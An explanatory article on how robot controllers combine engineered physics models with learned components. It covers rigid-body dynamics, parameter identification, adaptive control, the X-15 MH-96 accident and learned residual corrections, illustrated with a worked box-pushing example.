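# How robot control combines engineered world models with learned behaviour

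## The parts of a robot's controller and who supplies them

A robot's controller is the software that turns measurements into movement. *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2025) describes it by its inputs, which are signals from cameras, joint-angle sensors and microphones, and its outputs, which are signals that drive the joints. The software also needs a model of how the surroundings respond to the robot's actions, such as how far an arm swings for a given motor current or how quickly a floor slows a sliding object. People can write this model beforehand or a learning algorithm can derive it from data, and most controllers use some of both.

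For decades, robot controllers relied almost entirely on models written by engineers. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) traces these models back to rigid-body mechanics and optimal control. It also traces a parallel line of learning methods that starts with small neural networks for robot arms in the 1970s. By 1988 a network named ALVINN was steering a vehicle directly from sensor readings. Deep networks that map camera images to arm movements followed in the 2010s.

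Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez name the two ends of the range "design" and "evolution". At the design end, engineers break the problem into pieces and solve each one. This has worked well for space missions and nuclear reactors, where the input signals are fairly simple and the programmers know the possible situations in detail. At the evolution end, people build a simulation that covers the situations a robot might meet and let a general-purpose learning algorithm find behaviour that does well there. Even then, people do a good deal of design, because they have to choose the inputs and outputs, the measure of success, the learning algorithm and the training environments. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) also describes a spectrum between programming and data.

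### Once round the control loop

Suppose a robot arm has to push a box along a floor and let go, so that the box slides to rest on a mark. The controller runs the same cycle many times a second.

The controller starts with measurements, such as a camera image, the angles of the arm's joints and perhaps the force at the hand. From these the software estimates the state, written x, the set of quantities needed to predict what happens next. For the box, the state is mainly its position p and its speed v. Sensors seldom measure the state directly, so *Model Learning for Robot Control* (Nguyen-Tuong and Peters) uses one equation for how the state changes and another for what the sensors read in a given state, each with a noise term. A common tool for estimating the state is the Kalman filter, which predicts the new state from the old estimate and the last command, then corrects the prediction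 with the new measurement. *Robotic world models* (Sakagami, Lay and colleagues, 2023) uses this filter as its simplest example.

Next comes prediction. The dynamics are the rule by which the present state and an action, written u, produce the next state x':

x' = f(x, u)

If u is the forward force of the arm on a box of mass m, and Δt is a short time step, then while the box moves forward the rule is roughly

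p' = p + vΔt

v' = v + (u/m − μg)Δt

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and μ is the friction coefficient, which measures how strongly the floor resists sliding. Numbers such as m and μ are the model's parameters.

The controller then chooses an action using a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Some policies are a single formula or a neural network that outputs a command directly. Others contain a planner, a program that searches through possible actions, uses the dynamics to predict where each would lead, and picks the one that best serves the goal. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters distinguish a model, which describes how the system behaves, from a policy, which determines how to act on that system.

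The goal often takes the form of a reward, a number that scores what happens. For the box it could be minus the distance between the resting place and the mark. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the total reward rises. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez state the overall problem as finding the policy π that makes

Σ V(π, w) P(w)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over every possible world w, P(w) is the probability of meeting that world, and V(π, w) is the value of running the policy in it. A slippery floor and a rough floor are two different worlds in this sum.

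Motor controllers turn the chosen action into currents, the box moves, and the sensors take new measurements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) stresses that new observations can revise the estimated state, and so change the next action, without changing any of the model's parameters. Changing the parameters is training, which uses recorded experience and may happen elsewhere and much later. In engineering, feedback control means using measurements to keep a system near a target. When philosophers and lawyers ask who controls a robot, they mean who can foresee, shape, stop and answer for what it does.

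### The box that slides too far

Once the arm lets go, u is zero and friction slows the box at the constant rate μg. The mass drops out, and a box released at speed v slides a distance

d = v²/(2μg)

The mark is 0.17 m beyond the release point. The engineer assumes μ = 0.30, solves the formula for v and gets 1.0 m/s. But the floor's actual μ is 0.20, so the box released at that speed slides 0.255 m and stops 8.5 cm past the mark. The correct speed was about 0.82 m/s.

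The equation was right, but its value for the friction coefficient μ was wrong. Feedback during the push does not help because it holds the box to a target speed that is itself wrong, and after release the arm can no longer act on the box. Better cameras would not necessarily help either. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, whereas a small push can reveal how the object responds to force. Engineers could measure a few slides and fit μ to them, much as they have fitted the unknown parameters of written models since the early days of adaptive control. Alternatively, a learning algorithm could try different pushes until it settles near 0.82 m/s, in which case the software would not need a friction coefficient.

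### Four things called a world model

Robotics papers use "world model" for very different kinds of software. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one, and Sakagami and colleagues call the term a homonym for distinct concepts. Four uses of the term matter here.

Equations of motion are the oldest of these parts. The function f above is a world model in this sense because it predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) counts such physical models, containing positions, velocities, masses and friction coefficients, as one form of world model.

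A map or a list of facts can also be called a world model. Shakey, a mobile robot of the 1970s, stored logical statements about rooms, doors, objects and itself, which its other programs could add, delete, replace or fetch. A store like this records how things are and need not contain any rule for how they change. In the box example, a map would hold the position of the mark but nothing about friction. Sakagami and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up an object, drives off and drops it on the way without any sensor registering the fall. If the robot's store keeps only the latest entry, that entry still places the object in the gripper, and the attempt to put it down fails.

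A simulator is a program that computes, step by step, how a whole scene moves, including the robot's body, the objects and the contacts between them. Zhang and colleagues outline how engineers fit a simulator to a real place. The engineers reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, replay recorded interactions in the simulation, and tune its parameters until it matches the recordings. Cloth and other deformable objects, fluids, and granular materials such as sand are hard to model with hand-written equations, and *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) presents learned models as a way to approximate their behaviour from data.

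The remaining meaning of "world model" is a learned predictor. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought this meaning into deep learning in 2018. In their design, one neural network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and a second network predicts how that list will change after an action. Later systems predict whole video frames, the paths of selected points, or the truth of predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the box is at the door".

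Recent surveys have tried to limit what counts as a world model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) excludes an object detector unless it models change over time, but a system that combines learned and analytic parts can qualify. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires a predictor of how the robot and its surroundings evolve under actions, which rules out a network that only generates plausible video. People write an engineered model from physics or knowledge of the task, whereas a learned world model gets its content from data. Neither moves a robot by itself. As Zhang and colleagues say, a world model needs some planning, decision or control mechanism before it can complete a task.

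### Models at work on the robot and models left behind in training

A controller can consult its model while the robot is acting. Researchers call this decision-time planning, and its standard example is model predictive control. The program predicts the results of possible action sequences over a short period and selects the sequence that scores best. The robot typically carries out only the first action before it measures again and the program recalculates. A crude version for the box would try release speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s in the slide formula and keep the one that stops the box closest to the mark. If somebody moves the mark to 0.30 m, the same model gives a new speed of about 1.33 m/s without retraining.

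The alternative is to use the model only to improve the policy, while the robot is not acting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this background planning. An algorithm trains a policy on imagined experience generated from the model, and the policy can then run without the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model used at decision time can serve any reward function, but the search makes each decision much slower.

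Whether people wrote the model or it was learned does not determine when the controller uses it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classifies methods by whether the model is known or learned and whether the method also learns a lasting solution, such as a policy. A program can plan with a learned model or learn a policy from a known one. TD-MPC2, a 2023 system described in *World Models* (2026), uses a learned latent model to plan a short way ahead while it acts. Piccinini and colleagues observe that physics built into a network's architecture stays active when the robot runs, while physics that enters only through the training loss (the error score that training reduces) is no longer used once training ends.

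This affects how easy it is to correct a wrong assumption. If the box controller computes its speed from the formula at run time, changing μ from 0.30 to 0.20 corrects the next push. If a simulator with μ = 0.30 was used only to train a neural network, the error is spread across the network's weights, and editing the simulator has no effect until someone retrains the network. The exception is a policy that takes friction as an input.

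### What people can specify and what data can fill in

Engineers can build in more than equations. The list from Piccinini and colleagues includes conservation of energy and momentum, laws of friction and contact, bounds that keep parameters physically meaningful, and motor limits. They also note that strong assumptions can improve generalisation but may prevent a model from representing behaviour that departs from them.

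In the table, a residual is a learned term that corrects the output of an engineered model or controller. An operator describes an action symbolically, by the conditions it needs and the facts it changes, so that a planner can chain actions together.

| Part | In the box example | What learning can supply | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the equations | Constant slowing by friction, hence d = v²/(2μg) | A neural network in place of the equation | Engineers, from textbook mechanics |
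| Parameters | μ = 0.30 | A value fitted to measured slides | Engineers, component makers' data sheets, or the robot's own data |
| Residual | A correction for dust or a slight slope | The correction itself, from prediction errors | Data, with inputs and size limits chosen by engineers |
| Action effects (operators) | "Push" needs the hand behind the box and makes "box at mark" true | Conditions and effects, from recorded attempts | Programmers of the planning system |
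| Simulator | A virtual arm, box and floor | A learned predictor used as a simulator | Physics-engine developers; the robot team sets up the scene |
| Goal | Box at rest on the mark, with a penalty for distance | A reward inferred from demonstrations or human ratings | The customer or user states it; engineers turn it into a number |
| Run-time limits | A cap on hand speed; no push while a person is in the way | An estimate of where the safe region ends | The robot's maker for the motors; the installer for the workplace |

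The rows are largely independent. A team can keep the slide formula and learn μ, or keep both and learn only a residual. As a rule of thumb for dividing the work, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez suggest that engineers are best at specifying algorithms and the structure of a domain, and relatively poor at specifying detailed parameter values. The box example fits this rule because the engineer had the right formula and the wrong coefficient, but one invented example doesn't show that the rule holds for robots in general.

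Given the last column, it also seems too simple to speak of a single "designer". Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez divide the work into three phases. Engineers first fix the overall structure, then build and train general-purpose modules "in the factory". The robot then keeps learning "on the job" in a particular home or hospital, from instruction, demonstration and exploration, so the people who live or work there supply part of its behaviour.

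Factories already have a version of this. *Learning Skill-based Industrial Robot Tasks with User Priors* (2022) examines a method in which robot operators tell the learning algorithm where they expect good values for a skill's parameters to lie. These parameters often have a concrete meaning, so operators can draw on shop-floor experience to set them, though according to the paper a drastically wrong expectation can reduce performance. In the box example, the formula might come from the robot's maker, the 0.30 from a handbook, the simulator from a software firm and the position of the mark from a warehouse worker. A contractor might also have changed μ by polishing the floor.

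## Engineered equations whose numbers are fitted from data

The most conservative way to use data in a controller is to keep the equations and adjust only their numbers. For the box, engineers keep the slide formula and adjust μ. A robot arm needs a longer formula, but they treat it the same way.

### The rigid-body equation and two ways to use it

Engineers usually describe an arm as a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. Write q for the list of joint angles, q̇ for their speeds, q̈ for their accelerations and τ for the motor torques (turning forces). Then

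M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ

M(q)q̈ is the torque needed to accelerate the links. The inertia matrix M depends on the pose, because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. C(q,q̇)q̇ accounts for centrifugal and Coriolis effects, through which a moving joint pulls on the others. The term g(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity, while g without an argument is still 9.81 m/s². According to *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar, 2025), the equation is often a good approximation for robots that are rigid and heavy enough for inertia to dominate. The equation leaves out friction, motor behaviour and any bending of the links.

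Solved for q̈, the equation predicts how the arm will move. Read from left to right, it gives the torque that a wanted movement requires, and computed-torque control uses it in this direction. At each instant the program takes the desired angle q_d, speed and acceleration from the planned path. It measures the actual angle and speed and works out the error e = q_d − q. It then adds a correction to the desired acceleration and puts the result into the equation:

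τ = M(q)(q̈_d + K_v ė + K_p e) + C(q,q̇)q̇ + g(q)

K_v and K_p are gains, numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. If the model is exact, the other terms cancel, leaving ë + K_v ė + K_p e = 0, so the error dies away like the motion of a damped spring.

If a number in the model is wrong, the cancellation is incomplete. Take an arm with one link, where q is the angle above the horizontal:

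I q̈ + b g cos q = τ

Here I is the link's moment of inertia about the joint, and b is its mass times the distance from the joint to its centre of mass. Suppose the true values are I = 0.5 kg·m² and b = 0.8 kg·m, but the engineer has entered b = 0.7. When the target position is horizontal, the gravity term is 0.98 N·m too small. With K_p = 100, the arm droops about 1.1 degrees before the correction makes up the difference.

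Computed torque deals with one instant at a time, whereas model predictive control plans a short way ahead and replans after each action, so it can also account for limits that the robot has not yet reached. Starting from the measured state x₀, the program searches for the actions u₀ to u_N−1 that minimise the total cost over N steps, which penalises distance from the goal and wasted effort. It predicts each step with the model, x_k+1 = f(x_k, u_k), and rejects any sequence that breaks a limit on torque, speed or position.

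Suppose the box weighs 2 kg and the program wants to raise its speed by 0.2 m/s in a tenth of a second. With μ = 0.30, it calculates that it needs a force of 9.9 N. On the real floor, where μ is 0.20, that force adds about 0.3 m/s. The program measures the excess speed and plans again, but it still has the wrong μ, so its next prediction has the same kind of error. Geist and Trimpe (2020), in *Structured learning of rigid-body dynamics*, say that model predictive control depends on an accurate model, or at least benefits significantly from one.

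### Finding the numbers

The rigid-body equation is linear in the numbers that engineers usually don't know, even though it contains sines, cosines and products of speeds. In the one-link arm, the torque is I q̈ + b g cos q. The sensors supply q̈ and cos q, and the unknowns I and b only multiply these terms.

The same holds for a whole arm. Ten numbers describe how each link's mass is distributed: the mass, the mass times each of three coordinates of its centre, and six moments and products of inertia. A link's kinetic and potential energy are both linear in these ten numbers, and so are the equations of motion that engineers derive from the energies. They can therefore write

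τ = Y(q,q̇,q̈) a

where a lists the unknown parameters and Y contains only measurable quantities and known lengths.

To identify a, engineers move the arm along a path, record angles and torques at many instants, and stack the rows of Y into a tall matrix W. Least squares then picks the parameters that make the sum of the squared torque errors smallest:

â = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀτ

The hat marks an estimate. In 1986 Atkeson used this method on a PUMA industrial arm. Mower and colleagues report that the fitted parameters predicted torques significantly better than values from the arm's design drawings.

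The formula fails if the movement varies too little. If the one-link arm holds itself horizontal, the motor supplies 7.85 N·m, which gives b = 0.8. But q̈ is zero, so any value of I fits the data equally well and WᵀW has no inverse. If the arm instead accelerates upwards through the horizontal at 2 rad/s², the torque rises to 8.85 N·m, and the extra 1.0 N·m gives I = 0.5. A large arm needs a path on which the effects of all its parameters vary independently. Engineers have long designed such paths, and Nguyen-Tuong and Peters cite a 1992 paper by Gautier and Khalil on "exciting trajectories". But some parameters affect the torque only in combination, and no movement can separate them.

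Even when an equation fits the data well, its fitted parameters can be physically impossible. Geist and Trimpe report that when the equation leaves out a real force, least squares may compensate with values such as a negative mass. Mower and colleagues describe a later method by Sousa that restricts the search to parameters that some real distribution of mass could have.

The parameters of walking robots are harder to estimate because the ground pushes on the robots' feet. According to Mower and colleagues, Khorshidi rearranged the equations to eliminate these contact forces, then fitted the remaining parameters within physical limits. The resulting model predicted joint torques more reliably than neural-network estimators. This fits Geist and Trimpe's general comparison, in which analytical models need less data than purely learned ones and can remain valid where nobody has collected any,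 but make larger prediction errors when the physics is incomplete.

For the box, one trial is enough. The robot released it at 1.0 m/s and it slid 0.255 m, so

μ = v²/(2gd) = 1.0²/(2 × 9.81 × 0.255) = 0.20

The same formula then gives a release speed of 0.82 m/s for the mark at 0.17 m. If the camera measures the slide as 1 cm too long, though, the estimate comes out as 0.19 and the next box stops about 6 mm short. The robot can't estimate the mass from any number of slides, because mass dropped out of the slide formula. It has to measure force while it pushes.

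### Adjusting the numbers while the robot works

Identification normally happens before the job starts, but an adaptive controller keeps changing its parameters during operation, which helps when an arm picks up a load of unknown weight. Jean-Jacques Slotine and Weiping Li published the standard version for robot arms in the 1980s. Their paper *Adaptive Manipulator Control* (1987) describes it as simple and globally convergent, and refers to a demonstration on a real high-speed arm.

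The controller first combines the position error and the speed error into one quantity:

s = (q̇ − q̇_d) + Λ(q − q_d)

Λ is a positive gain. If s stays at zero, the position error shrinks exponentially, so the controller only has to drive s to zero. *Adaptive Control based Friction Estimation for Tracking Control of Robot Manipulators* (2024) gives the two laws that do this:

τ = Yâ − K_D s

dâ/dt = −ΓYᵀs

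The upper line computes the torque from the current estimates and subtracts a correction for the error. The lower line, the update law, changes each estimate in proportion to the error and to how strongly that parameter affects the torque at that moment. Γ sets the speed of learning. In this version, Y uses a reference speed and acceleration calculated from the desired path and the position and speed errors, so the robot doesn't need a sensor to measure its acceleration.

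Slotine and Li's proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and that the mathematics shows can never rise. Here it is

V = ½sᵀM s + ½(â − a)ᵀΓ⁻¹(â − a)

The left part measures the tracking error, the right part the error in the parameters. Putting the controller into the rigid-body equation gives

M ṡ + (C + K_D)s = Y(â − a)

so wrong parameters act as a disturbance on s. They contribute sᵀY(â − a) to the rate of change of the left part of V. The update law contributes exactly the opposite amount to the right part. The remaining terms in M and C cancel because of how the two matrices are related in any rigid mechanism, which leaves

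dV/dt = −sᵀK_D s

V therefore falls whenever s is not zero. Since V cannot fall below zero, s must approach zero, as *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinearly Parameterized Adaptive Control and Prediction* (2019) concludes using Barbalat's lemma. *Adaptive Control of Motor-Position-Controlled Flexible Joint Robots with Uncertain Joint Stiffness* (2026) applies the same kind of function to arms with springy joints of unknown stiffness.

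The parameter error does not appear in dV/dt. Once the arm follows its path perfectly, V stops falling and the update law stops changing the estimates, whatever their values. The proof shows that tracking errors vanish and parameter errors stay bounded, but not that the estimates become correct.

The box makes the consequence visible. While the arm pushes, the two unknowns are the mass m and the friction force F = μmg, and the rule is

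u = m v̇ + F

Suppose the arm pushes at a constant speed. The desired acceleration is zero, so the entry of Y that multiplies m is zero and the update law does not change the mass estimate. The estimate of F converges to the true 3.92 N, and the arm holds its speed exactly. But if the mass estimate started at 1.5 kg instead of the true 2 kg, the program calculates μ = 0.27, releases the box at 0.94 m/s, and the box stops 5.7 cm past the mark. An arm that sped up and slowed down during the push would have corrected both estimates.

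Control theorists call the missing condition persistent excitation, which means that the motion keeps exercising every parameter. *Persistency of excitation for uniform convergence in nonlinear control systems* gives an exact condition of this kind for Slotine and Li's controller. According to *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020), nobody has found simple rules for predicting which desired paths will satisfy such a condition in nonlinear systems, so engineers tend to choose paths that mix many frequencies. *Modular Lie Algebraic PDE Control of Multibody Flexible Manipulators* (2026) adds that excitation is a property of the actual movement, and that no controller design can enforce it.

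The tracking guarantee holds only if the equation has the right form, the true parameters stay constant, and the motors deliver the torque that the program commands. The worst known failure of an adaptive flight controller involved motors that could not keep up with its commands.

### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had a self-adjusting controller, the MH-96. Engineers fixed the controller's structure, and it changed only its gains, without estimating masses or aerodynamic coefficients. It was older than Slotine and Li's work and had no comparable proof.

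NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. A simple model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. The controller, called the MH-96, multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. In thin air these surfaces have little effect, so the gain must be high, but in dense air the same gain would make the aircraft unstable. The MH-96 had no measurement of air density, so it raised the gain until the aircraft was on the verge of oscillating and lowered it when the oscillation grew beyond a preset size.

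This worked well in many respects over 65 flights. The aircraft responded almost identically across very different aerodynamic conditions, and the engineers did not need accurate aerodynamic data to design the controller. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA judged the controller superior to the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s.

The engineers also knew its weaknesses. Slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the small oscillation that the controller relied on, so the gain stayed too high as the aircraft descended into thicker air. Large commands could push the tail surfaces to their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second and also hide the oscillation, which raised the gain further. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, reaching that limit in pitch could leave no movement for roll. On two flights, this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

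On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the aircraft on its last flight. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, one minute after launch, arcing from an experiment in a wing-tip pod disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported the warning lights that came on and continued with the planned experiments while the nose drifted slowly to the right. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the control room could not see the heading, and it told him that he was in good shape. He entered a spin at 230,000 feet, at five times the speed of sound.

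He recovered from it, but the aircraft was now upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation that swung the tail surfaces from one end of their travel to the other at full speed. The dive was carrying the aircraft into denser air, where it needed a lower gain, but the oscillation kept the gain changer from reducing it. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

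Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from this oscillation, but the accident as a whole to many other causes as well. Management had not required environmental tests of the experiment that caused the arcing. Neither the aircraft's design nor the ground controllers alerted Adams to the possibility of control problems and false data. His main attitude instrument had two display modes, and he seems to have mistaken one for the other. He also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The original accident board had put more weight on the pilot, citing distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. The later analysis found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments, and concluded that the flight would very likely have been recoverable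 if the ground controllers had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with two adaptive controllers, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the tail surfaces. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off heading and dived. With a modern controller whose stability proof takes account of the surfaces' limits, it recovered from the same fault. Dydek and colleagues conclude that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe, but the simulation does not support so broad a claim. It replaced the pilot with an automatic control loop, so it left out the possibility of the pilot misreading a display. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) found that electrical and instrument failures had substantially affected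 Adams's decisions. The simulation does make it plausible that a better update rule would have coped with a damaged control surface.

NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that the adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

### Foreseeing behaviour when only numbers change

The MH-96's engineers could have imagined everything it did in 1967, because they had seen excessive gains and saturated control surfaces on a ground simulator before the first flight. When a controller's form is fixed, engineers can examine every behaviour it could produce by trying the whole range of its numbers, even though they can't say which values it will settle on during a particular job.

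Suppose the engineer limits the box's friction coefficient μ to between 0.10 and 0.50. The program can then reject any fit outside that range, and the release speed for the 0.17 m mark must lie between 0.58 and 1.29 m/s. A person can also check whether the fitted value is plausible. For example, a coefficient of 0.05 on a dry concrete floor suggests that a sensor is faulty or the box has wheels.

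Checking each number separately is not enough, because a value that works in one condition can be dangerous in another. A high gain suited the X-15 in thin air but endangered it in dense air. Similarly, 1.29 m/s is the correct speed on the roughest floor, but if the robot uses that estimate on the most slippery floor, the box slides 0.85 m. The engineer can calculate this worst case before the robot moves, and keep people and shelves out of the way. The calculation assumes that friction slows the box at a constant rate.

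## Learned corrections added to an engineered model or controller

On many surfaces that assumption fails. Suppose the warehouse has put down a rubber mat on which the box slows at 1.5 + 1.0v m/s², so a fast box loses speed at a higher rate than a slow one. A box released at speed v₀ then slides

d = v₀ − 1.5 ln(1 + v₀/1.5)

which is 0.234 m from 1 m/s and 0.729 m from 2 m/s.

The engineer, who doesn't know this law, measures one slide at 1 m/s and fits the friction coefficient as before, which gives μ = 0.22. At 2 m/s the slide formula then predicts four times the distance, 0.935 m, but the box stops 0.206 m short of that. No value of μ fits both slides, because under constant friction the distance always grows with the square of the speed. Fitting μ at 2 m/s instead would make the prediction at 1 m/s about 5 cm too short.

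A more accurate equation would solve the problem, but often nobody knows what it is, or it takes too long to calculate while the robot is moving. Engineers can instead keep the existing equation and add a learned correction, called a residual, to its output. At 2 m/s, the residual should be −0.206 m.

### Correcting the prediction or correcting the command

A residual can correct the model's prediction:

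x' = f(x, u) + r(x, u)

Here f is the engineered dynamics and r is the learned term. To train r, the robot records the state, its action and the next state. A learning algorithm then fits r to the difference between the recorded next state and the one f predicted. This is supervised learning, in which every training example includes the right answer. A planner can then use f + r wherever it used f. On the mat, a planner with the corrected slide distance would choose 2.0 m/s for a mark at 0.729 m.

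The learned term can also correct the command:

u = u_engineered + u_learned

For the same mark, the constant-friction formula gives a release speed of 1.77 m/s, and the box stops at 0.60 m. The learned part has to add 0.23 m/s. This correction is harder to train because the data from a bad push include where the box went, but usually not which push would have been right. Researchers therefore tend to train it by reinforcement learning.

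A prediction residual does not depend on the goal, so the same r can be used for any mark. A command residual learned for one mark may be wrong for another, unless the mark's position is one of its inputs. However, a command residual has the advantage that it can compensate for faults outside the dynamics model, such as a camera that always locates the box 1 cm too far left.

Prediction residuals can also be inaccurate over long forecasts, because a small error in one step changes the starting point of the next and the errors can build up. For this reason, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning*, train the residual on whole stretches of recorded flight rather than single steps. Their program runs the corrected model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) forward over a stretch, compares the resulting path with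 the real one, and adjusts the residual to reduce the difference. It also needs no acceleration measurements, which tend to be noisy.

### Beyond the measured speeds

Suppose the robot has measured slides at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s, with residuals of 0, −0.066 and −0.206 m. The mark is then moved so far away that the box has to leave at 3 m/s, where the correct residual is −0.752 m. The robot has no data above 2 m/s, so its prediction depends on the type of learned term.

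A Gaussian process is a way of fitting curves that starts from an assumption about how closely the values at two inputs go together. A common choice for the covariance between the residuals at speeds v and v' is

σ² exp(−(v − v')²/2ℓ²)

σ sets how large residuals typically are, and ℓ sets how far apart two speeds can be before their residuals are nearly unrelated. The prediction at a new speed is a weighted sum of the measured residuals, and it comes with a standard deviation. With σ = 0.2 m, ℓ = 0.5 m/s and no measurement noise, the predicted curve passes through all three measurements. At 3 m/s the predicted residual is only −0.036 m because the nearest measurement is 1 m/s away, or 2ℓ. The corrected prediction there is almost the same as the constant-friction model's.

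Neural networks extrapolate differently. Many are built from units whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The output of such a network is made of straight segments joined at bends, and it continues in a straight line after the last bend. If the network fits the measurements at 1.5 and 2.0 m/s exactly and has no bend above 1.5 m/s, its output at 3 m/s is −0.487 m. The output of a network made of S-shaped units would flatten out instead.

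| Release speed (m/s) | Actual slide (m) | Constant friction alone (m) | With Gaussian process (m) | With straight-line network (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.729 | 0.935 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 2.5 | 1.029 | 1.461 | 1.310 | 1.115 |
| 3.0 | 1.352 | 2.104 | 2.068 | 1.617 |

The network is more accurate here, but mostly by luck, because the true residual keeps falling. If the extra drag had levelled off above 2 m/s, the straight line would have kept falling anyway. An ordinary network also doesn't indicate when an input is outside the range of its training data.

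The Gaussian process does give a warning, because its standard deviation rises from zero at the measured speeds to 0.20 m at 3 m/s. But the true residual at 3 m/s is 3.6 standard deviations from the prediction. The standard deviation can never exceed σ, which the engineer chose, or a program fitted, from slides at 2 m/s and below. The warning is therefore reliable only if that σ also suits faster slides. Guo and colleagues also mention a practical drawback, that the computation grows with the amount of training data.

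Engineers often want predictions to return to the engineered model where data are lacking. Piccinini and colleagues count a 2010 study by Nguyen-Tuong and Peters among the early examples. It used a robot arm's rigid-body equation as the mean of a Gaussian process, so that predictions far from the data return to that equation. This is sensible if the engineered model is roughly right everywhere, but on the mat it isn't, and its error grows with speed.

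If the engineer guesses that the missing effect is drag proportional to speed, two slides are enough to fit both coefficients of the deceleration law, and the new equation predicts 1.352 m exactly. A correct equation with fitted parameters extrapolates better than any residual, so a residual is mainly useful when nobody can guess the form of the missing effect.

Guo and colleagues use the learned residual in a planner, which chooses flight paths where the residual is small so that an ordinary controller with no learned part can follow them. This is useful when a team cannot change the controller that came with the robot. However, if the residual fades to zero outside its data, the planner may favour paths where nobody has taken measurements, so it would need some way to keep the robot near recorded flights.

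### From a model car to a throwing arm

Abbeel, Quigley and Ng described an early form of the idea in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2006). After each real trial, their algorithm adds a correction for every time step to a crude model, so that the model reproduces the trial exactly. The algorithm then uses the corrected model to choose a small change to the policy, which the robot tries out. The researchers tested the method on a flight simulator and a radio-controlled car and reported near-optimal performance after a small number of real trials. Because each correction applies to a single time step, it is only useful for paths close to the recorded one.

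Kloss, Schaal and Bohg (2017), in *Combining learned and analytical models for predicting action effects*, studied a robot pushing objects across a flat surface. Mechanics already has a well-known model for this, but the model needs quantities that are hard to extract from raw sensor data. They trained a neural network to supply those quantities and used the equations to predict the movement. Compared with a network that did both jobs, the combination needed significantly less training data and did better on pushes unlike those in training. Nothing corrects the output of the equations, so this is not strictly a residual. If the pushing model is wrong, as its assumption of constant friction is on the mat, the network can only compensate by distorting the inputs it supplies.

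Residual reinforcement learning adds a learned correction to the controller's command. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-written controller moved the gripper towards the gap, and a neural network added its own command to the controller's. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that decreased as the distance from the goal increased and as the standing blocks tilted or shifted.

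With the standing blocks aligned, the hand-written controller succeeded in all 20 trials, both alone and combined with the learned correction. The researchers then turned the blocks at random by 20 degrees in either direction, which partly closed the gap. The hand-written controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the combination in 15. Training took about 8,000 samples, or three hours on the real robot. The network had learned to nudge the standing blocks into place before pushing the new one in. Reinforcement learning without the hand-written controller learned more slowly and ended up worse. It also explored a wider range of positions during training, which could damage real hardware. Twenty trials of one task is a small test, but a difference of 13 successes is unlikely to be due to chance. The method also depended on a carefully built camera system to measure the positions and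 angles of the blocks.

In *TossingBot*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a command residual without the search for a good reward signal that reinforcement learning usually requires. Their robot arm picks objects out of a cluttered bin and throws them into boxes beyond its reach. The researchers fixed the release point and set the release angle to 45 degrees, so the system only has to choose the speed. A formula for a point mass flying without air resistance gives a first estimate of the speed, and a network uses a camera image of the bin to add a correction for each possible grasp. The correction matters because a screwdriver held by its shaft swings forward on release and flies further than one held by its handle, and air resistance slows a ping-pong ball.

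Every throw provides a training example, including the misses. The program records where the object landed and uses the formula to calculate the speed for that spot. The actual speed minus the calculated speed is the right correction for that landing point. The same method works for the box. The push at 1.77 m/s missed its mark and stopped at 0.60 m, for which the constant-friction formula gives 1.60 m/s, so the right correction for a mark at 0.60 m is +0.17 m/s.

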